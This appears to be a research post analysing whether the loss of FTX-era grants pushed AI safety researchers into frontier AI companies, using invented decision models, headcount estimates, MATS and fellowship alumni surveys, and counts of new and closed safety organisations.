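If the grant were certain, the researcher would need to value independence at only 220, the difference in pay. At *q* = 0.5 the break-even value is 460, and at *q* = 0.25 it is 940. The LTFF's acceptance rate fell by about the same proportion. Here is how three people with different values of *I* would choose:

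| Value of independence | Worth of declining at *q* = 0.5 | Worth of declining at *q* = 0.25 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 220 | 140 | Company in both cases |
| 600 | 370 | 215 | Independent, then company |
| 1,000 | 570 | 315 | Independent in both cases |

Halving the chance of a grant changes the decision only for people who have a company offer and value independence at between 460 and 940. Someone at 300 would join the company at either chance of a grant, and someone at 1,000 would stay out. If few people are in the range between, even a severe shortage of grants would change few decisions. Even the bottom of the range is high, since a researcher at 460 would give up several times the grant for a year of independence. That makes sense mainly for someone who thinks research outside the companies does far more good.

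The size of a grant matters much less than the chance of getting it. Cutting the grant from 80 to 60 raises the break-even value by only 20. This difference supports the advice in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that applicants might do better by asking for less. If asking for 60 restored the chance of getting the grant to 0.5, the break-even value would be 480 instead of 940.

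Better pay at the company can have the same effect as scarcer grants. With *q* still at 0.5, raising the company's offer from 300 to 540 would lift the break-even value to 940. Higher pay also has a larger effect when grants are scarcer. An extra 100 in salary raises the break-even value by 200 when *q* is 0.5, but by 400 when *q* is 0.25. So even if rising salaries were the main attraction, the funding loss could have increased their effect.

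The result depends heavily on how long the offer stays open. If the company keeps it open until the funder decides, anyone who values independence at more than 220 waits, takes the grant if it comes, and joins the company if it doesn't. Halving *q* from 0.5 to 0.25 then raises the share of these people who join from half to three-quarters, however much they value independence. The funding loss therefore affects even people who would never have accepted the offer while a grant was still possible.

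The example also leaves out other funders. If two funders decide independently and each approves a quarter of applications, the chance of getting at least one grant is about 44%. But their decisions are related, because they read similar applications and often ask the same advisers. The example ignores risk aversion too, which would make a steady salary more attractive to someone with rent to pay or a visa that depends on a job.

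The example's largest omission is applicants who had no offer from a company, like some of the commenters in the January 2023 thread. A lower *q* only makes them more likely to end up in the 60 job. The example also treats independence as a benefit, but some people think they can do more good inside a company. For them *I* is negative, and they would take the offer even if the grant were certain.

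### Grants as a route into the companies

A loss of grants could also have reduced the number of researchers joining companies. MATS participants use LTFF money partly to build a research record while they apply for jobs, and some grantees have returned money after getting a job. If the LTFF rejected such people at the start, a few would have missed the chance to become strong candidates for a company job in 2024.

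Research on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model, provides a possible case. The LTFF supported Smith and Hoagy Cunningham in this work, and their team's results resembled research that Anthropic published later. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported to work on the method, but did not name these researchers or say why they joined. Grants had apparently helped them get jobs at a company, the reverse of what Akash feared.

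The LTFF then raised its bar for interpretability research as a whole, partly because it thought the field was now less short of money and jobs elsewhere. Company hiring may therefore have helped make grants scarcer. Someone who simply compared grants with hiring in interpretability would see grants become harder to get as companies recruited, and could easily conclude that scarcer grants had led to the hiring rather than the reverse.

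### What people who moved have said

Few people who left a nonprofit for a frontier company have publicly explained why, and it is hard to find any who name lost funding as the reason. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since early 2019 and came to lead the team that examined its main beliefs about advanced AI. He left on 31 October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to write the document that describes the character and behaviour the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have.

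His main reason was that he thought working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he wasn't confident of this and partly wanted to find out. He saw designing an AI's character as a technical and philosophical problem with rapidly rising stakes, and thought his background suited him to it especially well.

Carlsmith raised a serious objection to his own plan, which is that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would help little with those. He answered that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly written instructions, and that some cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience. The content of the instructions might also affect how well developers can get a model to follow them, and it could matter for other dangers, such as people using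 AI to seize power.

He had been writing about frontier AI development from a distance, and he also wanted to learn how his ideas about alignment would work in practice, alongside people who might carry them out. If the first job was a bad fit, he was also interested in other work at Anthropic.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he was less sure than he would have liked. He accepted that it might already employ too much of the field's talent, which gave safety researchers a reason to think hard about nonprofits, governments and other companies. He joined anyway because he thought he could do this particular work notably better at Anthropic, and he saw some benefit in having more colleagues with the same focus.

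He does not mention any loss of funding, and he praises Open Philanthropy at length for giving him time to think and supporting his independent writing. A shortage of grants is a very poor explanation for his move, because his employer was the field's largest funder, in a year when its grants for technical safety more than tripled. Two of his former colleagues on AI questions also left Open Philanthropy in 2025, but they went to outside organisations, Tom Davidson to Forethought and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research.

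In his post, Carlsmith emphasizes expected influence far more than any other reason. He mentions colleagues as a lesser benefit, which fits Hobbhahn's observation that many people dislike working alone on a grant.

Researchers rarely cite money as a reason for their choice of employer. But the LTFF usually paid grantees about 70% of what they could earn elsewhere, so many independent researchers took a pay cut even when funding was plentiful. Carlsmith treats salary and shares as possible sources of bias, though he later said that financial security and his family were factors in his decision to accept Anthropic's equity.

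**Job security** is the motive most closely tied to the funding loss. It clearly mattered to the researcher whose grant fell through in 2023, but that researcher was considering earning to give. Carlsmith had no evident reason to worry about job security.

Compute, the processing power needed to train and test models, probably matters more to researchers who run experiments than to philosophers. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for a study of how well models follow instructions, and he and his co-authors published the results. Money for small experiments was therefore available outside the companies, but a grant of that size would not pay for training a frontier model or studying its internals. Experimental researchers therefore have a strong reason to move to these companies that is unrelated to FTX.

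### Why farewell posts are weak evidence

The people who publish long explanations of why they changed jobs are mostly senior and already have an audience. Carlsmith, for example, was used to writing in public and had seven years of work to look back on. A 24-year-old who took a job at OpenAI after their second LTFF application failed would have much less reason to write a farewell post. If the loss of funding mainly pushed people like that into AI companies, few farewell posts would mention it.

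Researchers who do write about their choice of employer have reasons to leave things out. They may not want to disclose that a funder rejected them, and complaining about the funder is unwise if they may apply again. Salary is awkward to discuss in a community that admires sacrifice. A wish to do more good is easier to admit, and it may well be sincere even when it isn't their only reason.

Employers can also affect what researchers publish. Carlsmith showed his post to communications staff at both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. He was open about many doubts, including whether Anthropic does more good than harm. But he declined to explain his thinking about what else he might have done, which matters most for judging what he would have chosen in other circumstances.

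Even a candid writer might not know that the funding loss had played a part. Suppose a founder gave up on a new nonprofit in early 2023 because no donor would pay for it, and a researcher who would have worked there joined Google DeepMind a year later. Having never heard of the planned nonprofit, the researcher would truthfully say that DeepMind was the best place available.

Public explanations for joining frontier AI companies almost never mention lost funding. This is only weak evidence against the claim that lost funding pushed researchers to join. Matching the applicants whom funders rejected with the dates of the companies' job offers would provide much better evidence, but funders and companies keep those records private.

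## How many safety researchers the companies could hire

A researcher whose grant fell through in 2023 could take a safety post at a frontier AI company only if one was open. The companies don't publish how many safety posts they have. Outsiders have made several very different estimates, mainly because they disagree about whom to count.

### Team sizes from 2023 to 2026

McAleese's funding overview roughly estimates that in 2023 Google DeepMind had 5 to 20 safety staff, OpenAI had 5 to 20 and Anthropic had 10 to 40, or 20 to 80 altogether. He used these ranges only to estimate what the companies spent on safety, so the ranges didn't have to be precise.

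In September 2025 McAleese counted again, including only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated, partly from the companies' published research agendas, that there were 30 people at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. A reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating teams that had grown quickly, and that his method missed people who work on safety only some of the time.

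*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, gives a much higher number. The companies declined to give Olson staff figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from the web. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's second-hand summary of the column, puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave roughly 50 for Google DeepMind.

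Glass.ai deliberately counted a wide range of people, including those who keep the systems secure or try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report software flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still told Olson that the estimates were too low, but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people who do it.

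| Date and source | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, McAleese | 10–40 | 5–20 | 5–20 | Safety team, loosely defined |
| September 2025, McAleese | 40 | 30 | 15 | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams |
| March 2026, Glass.ai | 119 | about 50 (by subtraction) | about 200 (second-hand) | Anyone whose work relates to safety, including security and users' wellbeing |

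The companies can't have gone from 85 safety staff to more than 360 in six months, so most of that jump must come from the change of definition. McAleese's two estimates, which are easier to compare, imply that the three companies added between 5 and 65 technical safety posts in two years, or about 35 if the true figure for 2023 was in the middle of his range. The companies also had to replace people who left, so they hired more than that, but probably dozens a year rather than hundreds. The 85 people he counted in 2025 were about a seventh of the roughly 620 technical safety researchers he found across the field.

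Job advertisements are an unreliable guide to how many posts were open. Epoch AI warns that a single listing for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

### More qualified people than places

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that the field needed more organisations. He estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many people able to do useful safety work as there were places for them. The lower figure covers only people who could contribute within about a month of being hired, while the higher one also includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

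He based this partly on Apollo's first hiring round, which was still open. He thought those applicants alone could probably staff a handful of new organisations. He also knew of many people rejected by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the leading nonprofits who he thought should clearly have had a job somewhere. Training programmes were crowded too. MATS accepted about 60 of the 460 applicants to its summer 2023 programme.

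Some people objected that new nonprofits would tie up talented researchers who could do more good at the companies. This didn't worry Hobbhahn, who wrote that the companies could probably "snatch" anyone they wanted, because they had far more money, status, computing power and mentors to offer.

Later reports about pay support him. Fortune (2025) reported that some top AI researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that OpenAI had reportedly offered researchers bonuses of over $2 million and at least $20 million in additional equity to stop them leaving for a rival. These offers went to leading AI researchers in general, and a typical safety researcher earned far less. But a single equity package of that size is more than four times what the LTFF gave to AI safety in 2023. Even with FTX's money, a nonprofit could not have outbid OpenAI for anyone the company was determined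 to hire or keep.

If Hobbhahn is right on both points, the companies could hire almost anyone they want and already turn away good applicants. Something other than the number of applicants must then limit their hiring, so the loss of grants can't have done much to enlarge their safety teams.

Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid method for his numbers and that, as the founder of a new organisation, he was biased. His ratio also covers the whole field, including small nonprofits, and his standard of "could contribute within six months" is probably much lower than Anthropic's. Even if there were ten good candidates for every place in the field, a particular team at Anthropic might consider only one or two. The queue weakens the causal claim only if the people in it are good enough for the companies to hire.

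Hobbhahn also expected some people to join capabilities teams at technology companies if they could not find safety work. Heavy competition for safety jobs does not prevent that and may encourage it.

### An invented example of a queue

Suppose the frontier companies have 60 safety posts to fill in a year and 600 equally qualified applicants, so each applicant has a 10% chance of being hired. Now suppose another 100 equally qualified people lose their grants and apply too.

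There are now 700 applicants for 60 posts, so each applicant's chance of being hired falls to about 8.6%. About 9 of the 100 former grantees get a post. The companies still hire 60 people, so those 9 take posts that would otherwise have gone to the original applicants. The other 91 former grantees have to find something else to do.

In this example, the funding loss pushes nine people into the companies, and each could truthfully say, "I would not be here if I had kept my grant." Someone who interviewed them could easily and wrongly conclude that the collapse had enlarged the companies' safety teams by nine, because the interviews would leave out the nine people who would otherwise have been hired.

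The effect on research outside the companies depends on which nine people the companies would otherwise have hired. If they stay at nonprofits, the nonprofits and grant-makers have lost nine researchers to the companies and kept nine they would otherwise have lost. If they were new PhDs who now go into ordinary software work, safety research outside the companies has nine fewer people. In either case, the 91 who were not hired matter much more to the field than the nine who were.

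Now suppose the companies create posts when good applicants appear. If they add one post for every 20 extra applicants, they add five for the 100 newcomers. If they always hire one applicant in ten, they add ten.

| New posts created | Total hired | Former grantees hired | Original applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8.6 | 51.4 |
| 5 | 65 | 9.3 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 60 |

The number of former grantees hired hardly changes from row to row, but the effect on total hiring ranges from zero to ten. So even with a perfect record of where former grantees went, we could not tell whether the funding loss had increased company hiring. We would also need to know how many people the companies had planned to hire.

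The number of former grantees hired depends much more on how strong they are as candidates. If a company were twice as likely to choose a given former grantee as any other applicant, about 15 of the 100 would be hired instead of 9. If only half of the 100 applied and had the same chance as other applicants, about 5 would be hired.

If there is no queue of suitable applicants, the loss of grants can increase the companies' total hiring. With 60 posts and only 40 people good enough to fill them, 20 posts stay empty. Once 100 equally good researchers lose their grants, the companies can fill those 20 posts, and total hiring rises from 40 to 60. The effect on total hiring therefore depends heavily on whether the companies had too many suitable applicants or too few, which probably differed between junior and senior researchers.

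### What employers were looking for

The best evidence on that point comes from two sets of interviews that MATS arranged with people who run or fund safety research. For the first set, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews in early 2024. The safety teams at the frontier companies most wanted to hire experienced experimenters with a strong background in machine learning. The teams had a large backlog of experiments to run, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nearly every job also required excellent software skills, because a weaker programmer could get lost in the enormous codebase of a company like OpenAI.

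A backlog suggests that the companies wanted more people of this kind than they could find. An experienced experimenter who became available after a nonprofit ran out of money might therefore have joined a company without displacing another candidate. According to the same interviews, however, few organisations of any sort wanted theorists whose main strength was new ideas about alignment, unless they had an impressive record.

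Small nonprofits with fewer than ten staff also wanted experimenters, and insisted less on long experience. But yams and colleagues found that these organisations were generally short of money. The companies and the nonprofits therefore wanted some of the same people, but only the companies could easily pay them. This is probably the most plausible way the funding loss could have sent good researchers to the companies.

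MATS conducted the second set of interviews in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. By then many promising junior researchers were trying to enter the field, but technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire more juniors could take on only as many as their senior staff had time for, so employers preferred people who could work with little supervision from the start.

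When a company is short of supervisors, hiring a senior researcher also lets it hire more juniors. Suppose a company has 60 junior posts because its 12 senior researchers can each supervise five people. If it hires a former grantee who can also supervise five, it has room for six more staff, including the grantee. A few senior researchers leaving underfunded nonprofits could therefore have led to a noticeable rise in company hiring, even with a long queue of juniors. It is unknown whether this happened in 2023, and a shortage of supervisors in late 2025 doesn't prove that there was one two years earlier.

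Some large organisations had enough senior people to take on more staff but could not do so because of their internal rules on headcount. If this was also true of a company's safety team in 2023, the number of posts was fixed, as in the first row of the table.

Employers in late 2025 relied most on the word of someone they trusted who had worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews or published papers. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one complaint went, every professor describes their students as brilliant. Some employers thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether someone could do independent research or only worked well under close supervision.

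People living on personal grants were at a disadvantage in hiring. Someone who had worked alone for a year might have good results but nobody to vouch for how they got them. A former employee of Redwood Research or a MATS participant with a well-known mentor would have had a better chance. The example above gives all 700 applicants the same chance, so it probably overstates how many independent researchers would be hired and understates how many nonprofit staff would.

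MATS also found that some safety jobs at the companies were barely open to outsiders. The companies distinguish research, which tries out new ideas, from implementation, which builds those ideas into products. An implementation job might involve making a model produce fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies filled these jobs largely with their own engineers, who already knew their systems. Many of the 373 people Glass.ai counted may do work of this kind. If so, the number of posts open to former grantees was well below 373.

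Automation was starting to raise the hiring standard further. Senior engineers benefited much more from AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code without noticing. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. By then, a junior researcher who lost funding would be even less likely to end up in a company job.

These interviews are limited evidence because both sets took place after the winter of 2022–23, when people were losing their FTX grants. The 2025 write-up also summarizes impressions and gives no vacancy counts, and MATS, which depends on donations, benefits if donors believe that the field needs better training.

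### Why the companies created more posts

ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* describes what followed as a race in which Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon hurried to put AI into their products, while OpenAI, Anthropic and other start-ups competed with increasingly powerful models. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, more than 300 times what the Future Fund had granted to AI safety.

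ChatGPT's success gave the companies reasons unrelated to philanthropy to hire safety staff, and they would have created these posts even if FTX had survived. They needed people to stop products with millions of users from giving dangerous advice. Growing public concern about AI also made a respectable safety team more valuable.

ChatGPT probably also increased the number of applicants, because its release led more people to believe that AI was dangerous and worth working on. Former grantees then faced more competition for each job.

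Economists usually tell a push from a pull by looking at pay. Employers can fill posts without raising salaries when many researchers have lost their grants and need jobs, but salaries rise when employers compete for staff. The offers that Fortune described in 2025 clearly fit the pattern of competition, but they concern the whole market for top AI researchers, and the shortage of grants had largely ended by then. Salaries for new safety staff in 2022 and 2023 would be much more informative, but no company has published them.

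OpenAI is the clearest case of a company deciding to create safety jobs. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. A team with that much computing power would need researchers whether or not philanthropists were making grants. But the LTFF ran short of money that same summer. An independent researcher could have been refused a grant and seen OpenAI advertise for alignment researchers in the same month, so it is hard to separate the effect of lost grants from the effect of new jobs.

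According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Sutskever and Leike left. McAleese's 2025 figure of 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI is no higher than his range for 2023, although the company grew enormously in between. The size of a safety team depended on whether managers wanted a large one, as well as on money.

Anthropic's finances show how quickly money stopped being the main obstacle to hiring safety researchers. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Financial Express' summary of the documents the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. McAleese put the full cost of an Anthropic employee at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, a safety team of 25 would have cost $15 million in 2023, over a third of the company's revenue, so in practice investors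 were paying for it.

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At the same rate, the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found would cost about 0.2% of that amount for a full year, or about 1% if each cost five times as much. A lack of money can't explain why Anthropic had 119 such people rather than 500.

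The company's workforce also grew much faster than its known safety staff. LinkedIn listed 164 Anthropic employees at the time of McAleese's first estimate. The prospectus gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the latest 12 months, which implies roughly 5,300 people, about a thirtyfold increase. Safety staff grew three- to twelvefold, even if we compare a narrow count in 2023 with a broad one in 2026. The comparison is rough because Anthropic would dispute the second count and staff numbers rose further between March and September 2026. But if a surplus of cheap safety researchers had been driving the company's hiring, we would expect safety staff to have grown at least as fast as everyone else, so general company growth explains the pattern better.

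### FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic was about 16 times the $32 million in Future Fund safety grants that McAleese counted. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that might have employed the same researchers, received $1.25 million.

FTX's collapse made the nonprofits poorer, but Anthropic kept the money it had received. Unlike the Future Fund's grantees, Anthropic had issued shares to FTX in exchange for the money, so FTX's bankruptcy estate could recover value by selling those shares to other investors and had no need to take the money back. The estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion in total, which went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

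It is harder to say how many safety posts the $500 million paid for, because much of a frontier company's money goes on computing power, and another investor might have stepped in if FTX had not. The sum was large for a company whose revenue a year later was only $41 million. But The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, and FTX's contribution was less than half of one percent of that.

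FTX's investment helps to explain why Anthropic could afford to hire safety researchers in 2023. But FTX invested before it collapsed in November 2022, so Anthropic would have had the money even if FTX had survived.

The shares matter more for how much the Future Fund could have given in later years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If FTX had survived and kept its stake, its founders would have owned shares worth many times what they paid, even after Anthropic issued new shares that reduced FTX's portion. The Future Fund could then have given far more to independent researchers than it did in 2022, though part of its money would have come from the success of a company that many of them might have wanted to criticise.

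## Where safety researchers went after 2022

Nobody has published a list of the people who lost Future Fund money and the jobs they took next. The closest substitutes are surveys of people who went through training programmes and one researcher's attempt to count the staff of every safety organisation. These are a fair guide to how many people stayed in the field, but a much less reliable one to how many worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind rather than for other employers.

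### Early MATS alumni

The training programme MATS ran its first four rounds between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Many of its early alumni were therefore looking for work or grants when FTX collapsed or in the following year, when funding was scarce. In early to mid-2024 MATS asked alumni of these rounds what they were doing, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it is misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

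The 29% is about 21 people who were still working without an employer well over a year after the crash, compared with about 35 who had a safety job of any kind. Independent research continued, at least among people whose mentors could recommend them to funders.

MATS did not break its results down by employer or by round, so it is harder to tell where the 35 worked. When a reader asked about the frontier companies, MATS replied that people on company safety teams had generally chosen the alignment and control category and that it was looking up each person's employer separately. The companies could have employed anywhere from a handful of the 35 to most of them.

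The anonymous career plans that MATS published varied. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and so was leaving a university rather than a lapsed grant. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and wanted to stop living on short-term grants because they were too stressful, but had no job to go to.

About 85 of the roughly 157 alumni of the four rounds did not answer. The true share still doing alignment work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in a MATS questionnaire, so the 78% found among respondents is probably too high.

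MATS later gave a similar figure in a call for applications to its ninth programme, writing that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It said more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, several nonprofits "and more". That total, which comes from an advertisement, combines the companies with the organisations that compete with them for staff, so it doesn't show which group employed more of the alumni.

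MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. A breakdown of 106 of them includes a "frontier lab" column with values between 50% and 100%. The breakdown does not define this column, which overlaps heavily with the column for AI safety organisations. In the most recent group, 94% of respondents count under safety organisations and 100% under "frontier lab". The column is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of alumni who worked at frontier AI companies.

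In the same breakdown, nine of the ten respondents from the summer 2023 programme had received funding at some point after it, although they finished during the worst of the LTFF's shortage. The respondents volunteered, so other participants that summer may have done worse. They also answered two years later, so some of the money may have come late.

### Trainees who wanted company jobs

MATS lets some participants continue their research for about four more months. To join the April to July 2024 extension, participants generally had to find their own funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. They were trained researchers living on grants, and most hoped to work at a frontier company.

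About five months after the extension ended, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 participants. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no job. One had co-founded a small interpretability organisation, Decode Research. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier company and then did so. One person joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety.

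The sample is only 18 people, and five months is not long to find a job. The follow-up also took place more than a year after the worst of the funding shortage. But the result fits the idea that a junior researcher could not simply move to Anthropic when a grant ran out. The companies had smaller safety teams in 2023, so moving was probably no easier then.

Jobs had been scarce for newcomers even when grants were plentiful. Ryan Kidd, who has helped run MATS since 2022, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that money was everywhere in the summer of that year and people flocked to the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few of them got jobs. He thought they had come about two years too soon.

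### Alumni of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers a much larger sample, drawn from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. The largest groups were 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance. Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits.

If more than half of the 80% worked for nonprofits, fewer than 40% of all the alumni did safety work elsewhere. That group includes people at universities, governments and start-ups as well as frontier companies, so the companies' safety teams can't have been the most common destination. However, about a third of the places in the sample were on fellowships for policy research, policy careers or journalism. Few of these fellows would have applied for a technical job at OpenAI, and the share working for nonprofits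 may be lower among technical researchers.

A commenter on Clay's post objected that "for profit" was the wrong category. It includes both start-ups that sell safety tests and companies like OpenAI that build the systems people worry about. The commenter asked how many fellows worked at frontier companies, at which ones, and in what roles. Clay replied that about 4.5% of the sample, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. He gave no figure for those on the safety teams, the group Akash's forecast was about.

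Even the 4.5% figure depends on knowing what work each person does, which a job title may not reveal. The MATS respondent who was leaving a PhD for Anthropic expected to be a "Member of Technical Staff", doing safety research on a team that studies models deliberately trained to misbehave. A LinkedIn profile with only that title wouldn't distinguish this person from someone making Claude more powerful.

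Clay described his results as a rough indication. He used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of AI safety work, and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". Several readers were surprised that 80% had stayed. That figure may well be too high, because the sample includes people who were still on a fellowship and leaves out anyone who didn't list theirs on LinkedIn. Someone who had given up on safety research might not bother to list it. 72 people in the sample took another fellowship after the one Clay was studying, so some of those "working in AI safety" may have been in training again.

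### The companies' share of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the source of McAleese's estimates of company team sizes, counts people across the whole field by named employer but does not follow individuals. It also covers about 70 technical organisations and research groups, with a founding year and a staff estimate for each. McAleese (2025) found these groups with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

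He arrived at 604 full-time technical safety staff in September 2025. Adding up his entries by type of employer gives this picture:

| Employer | Technical safety staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 85 | 14% |
| Meta | 5 | 1% |
| Other organisations that existed by the end of 2022 | 276 | 46% |
| Other organisations that started in 2023 or later | 238 | 39% |

The last two rows include some commercial start-ups as well as nonprofits, universities and public institutes. By this count, new organisations employed nearly three times as many technical safety researchers as the three companies. The UK AI Security Institute had 50, compared with 40 at Anthropic.

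The companies had an even smaller share of policy and governance work. McAleese estimated that about 500 people did non-technical safety work, including ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or 4% in total. A reader pointed out that he had left out Anthropic, so the true share must be higher.

On a middle estimate, the three companies' share of technical safety researchers has fallen since FTX collapsed, from about 17% to 14%. McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical researchers in 2022, and his funding overview put the companies' safety staff at between 20 and 80 in 2023, which is between 7% and 27% of the field. Taking the middle of that range, the number of company researchers grew by 70%, from 50 to 85, but the rest of the field grew faster.

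The companies employ far more safety researchers than they used to, but the range for their early headcount is too wide to tell whether their share of the field rose or fell. If they had only 20 safety researchers in 2023, their share doubled.

Most of the growth in technical safety researchers was probably outside the three companies. The field gained about 300 between 2022 and 2025, while the companies gained between 5 and 65 from 2023 to 2025, which is at most about a fifth of the increase. Their true share could be somewhat higher, because the company estimate leaves out anyone they hired between 2022 and 2023.

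We have only the two rough points for the companies' share, because we lack staff numbers from the years in between. The founding dates in McAleese's table are not a reliable substitute. If each organisation had always had its 2025 staff, the companies' share would have fallen from 22% at the end of 2022 to 14%, but this assumption makes a fall almost inevitable. The three companies all existed by 2022, so they are counted at full size from the start, and every organisation founded later lowers their share.

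These percentages also depend on whom we count. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI told McAleese that he had listed ten people there when the right number was about 18. The same commenter thought McAleese was also missing a number of Chinese groups and many university researchers who work on safety but don't call it that. Adding them would reduce the companies' share, as would adding independent researchers. The 2022 estimate included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, some of them independent, but the 2025 table lists only two individuals. With another 80 people in 2025, the companies' share would be about 12%.

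A broader definition of safety staff at the companies has a much larger effect. If we replace McAleese's 85 with the 373 people that Glass.ai found in 2026 and leave the rest of the table unchanged, the companies' share rises to 42%. This isn't a fair comparison, because it applies Glass.ai's broad definition only to the companies. Kidd has estimated that the whole field has between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time workers, without spelling out his definition. The 373 people would be between 9% and 19% of that total.

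Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field should grow faster and give more credit to people who start organisations. A critic replied in the comments that scaling up the field was "just shoveling talent" into frontier companies. McAleese's numbers don't support the idea that most safety researchers work at those companies. The critic could still be right about the most sought-after researchers, because a headcount treats a famous researcher and a recent graduate equally.

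### New organisations and closures

Organisations outside the frontier companies grew partly because people kept starting new ones. Sorting McAleese's technical organisations by founding year gives the following:

| Year of founding | Organisations and groups | Staff in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 110 |
| 2022 | 14 (one since closed) | 117 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 24 |

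More organisations started in 2024 than in any other year, but only one more than in 2022. The number dipped in 2023, when grants were hardest to get. Most of the 2024 newcomers were tiny, with a median of three people. Two of the 15, the interpretability companies Goodfire and Transluce, had more than half of that year's staff between them. (Transluce is a nonprofit research lab and Goodfire a start-up, so not all of these jobs depended on donors.)

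The 2023 group was smaller but employed more people. Three organisations account for 100 of its 136 staff: the UK AI Security Institute (50), the model-testing nonprofit METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). METR grew out of the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, so not every new organisation on the list is a new group of people.

Governments also became a substantial employer in this period. McAleese lists 75 technical and governance staff at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office and ten at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of which existed when FTX went bankrupt. Their total of 135 is higher than the 105 he lists for the same kinds of work at the three frontier companies, though he had to guess how many people at many of the policy organisations worked on AI safety.

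Former trainees started some of the new organisations. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. One respondent to its 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Kidd knew of roughly 150 organisations that promote AI safety, but he could name only two start-ups that came out of the field and sold training environments or data to AI developers, Mechanize and Calaveras. His critic expected many more.

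Other organisations closed or changed direction. McAleese lists three that stopped technical safety research in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an alignment group at New York University. He counts 25 technical staff across the three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to advocacy, where he counts five people.

The real number of closures was probably higher. Kidd told Haimes that many field-building projects had started around the summer of 2022 and that MATS, which never took FTX money, was one of the few to survive. Someone searching the web two years later could easily have missed a project that began that spring and closed in 2023. The table therefore probably understates how many organisations started in 2022 and makes the field's growth look smoother than it was.

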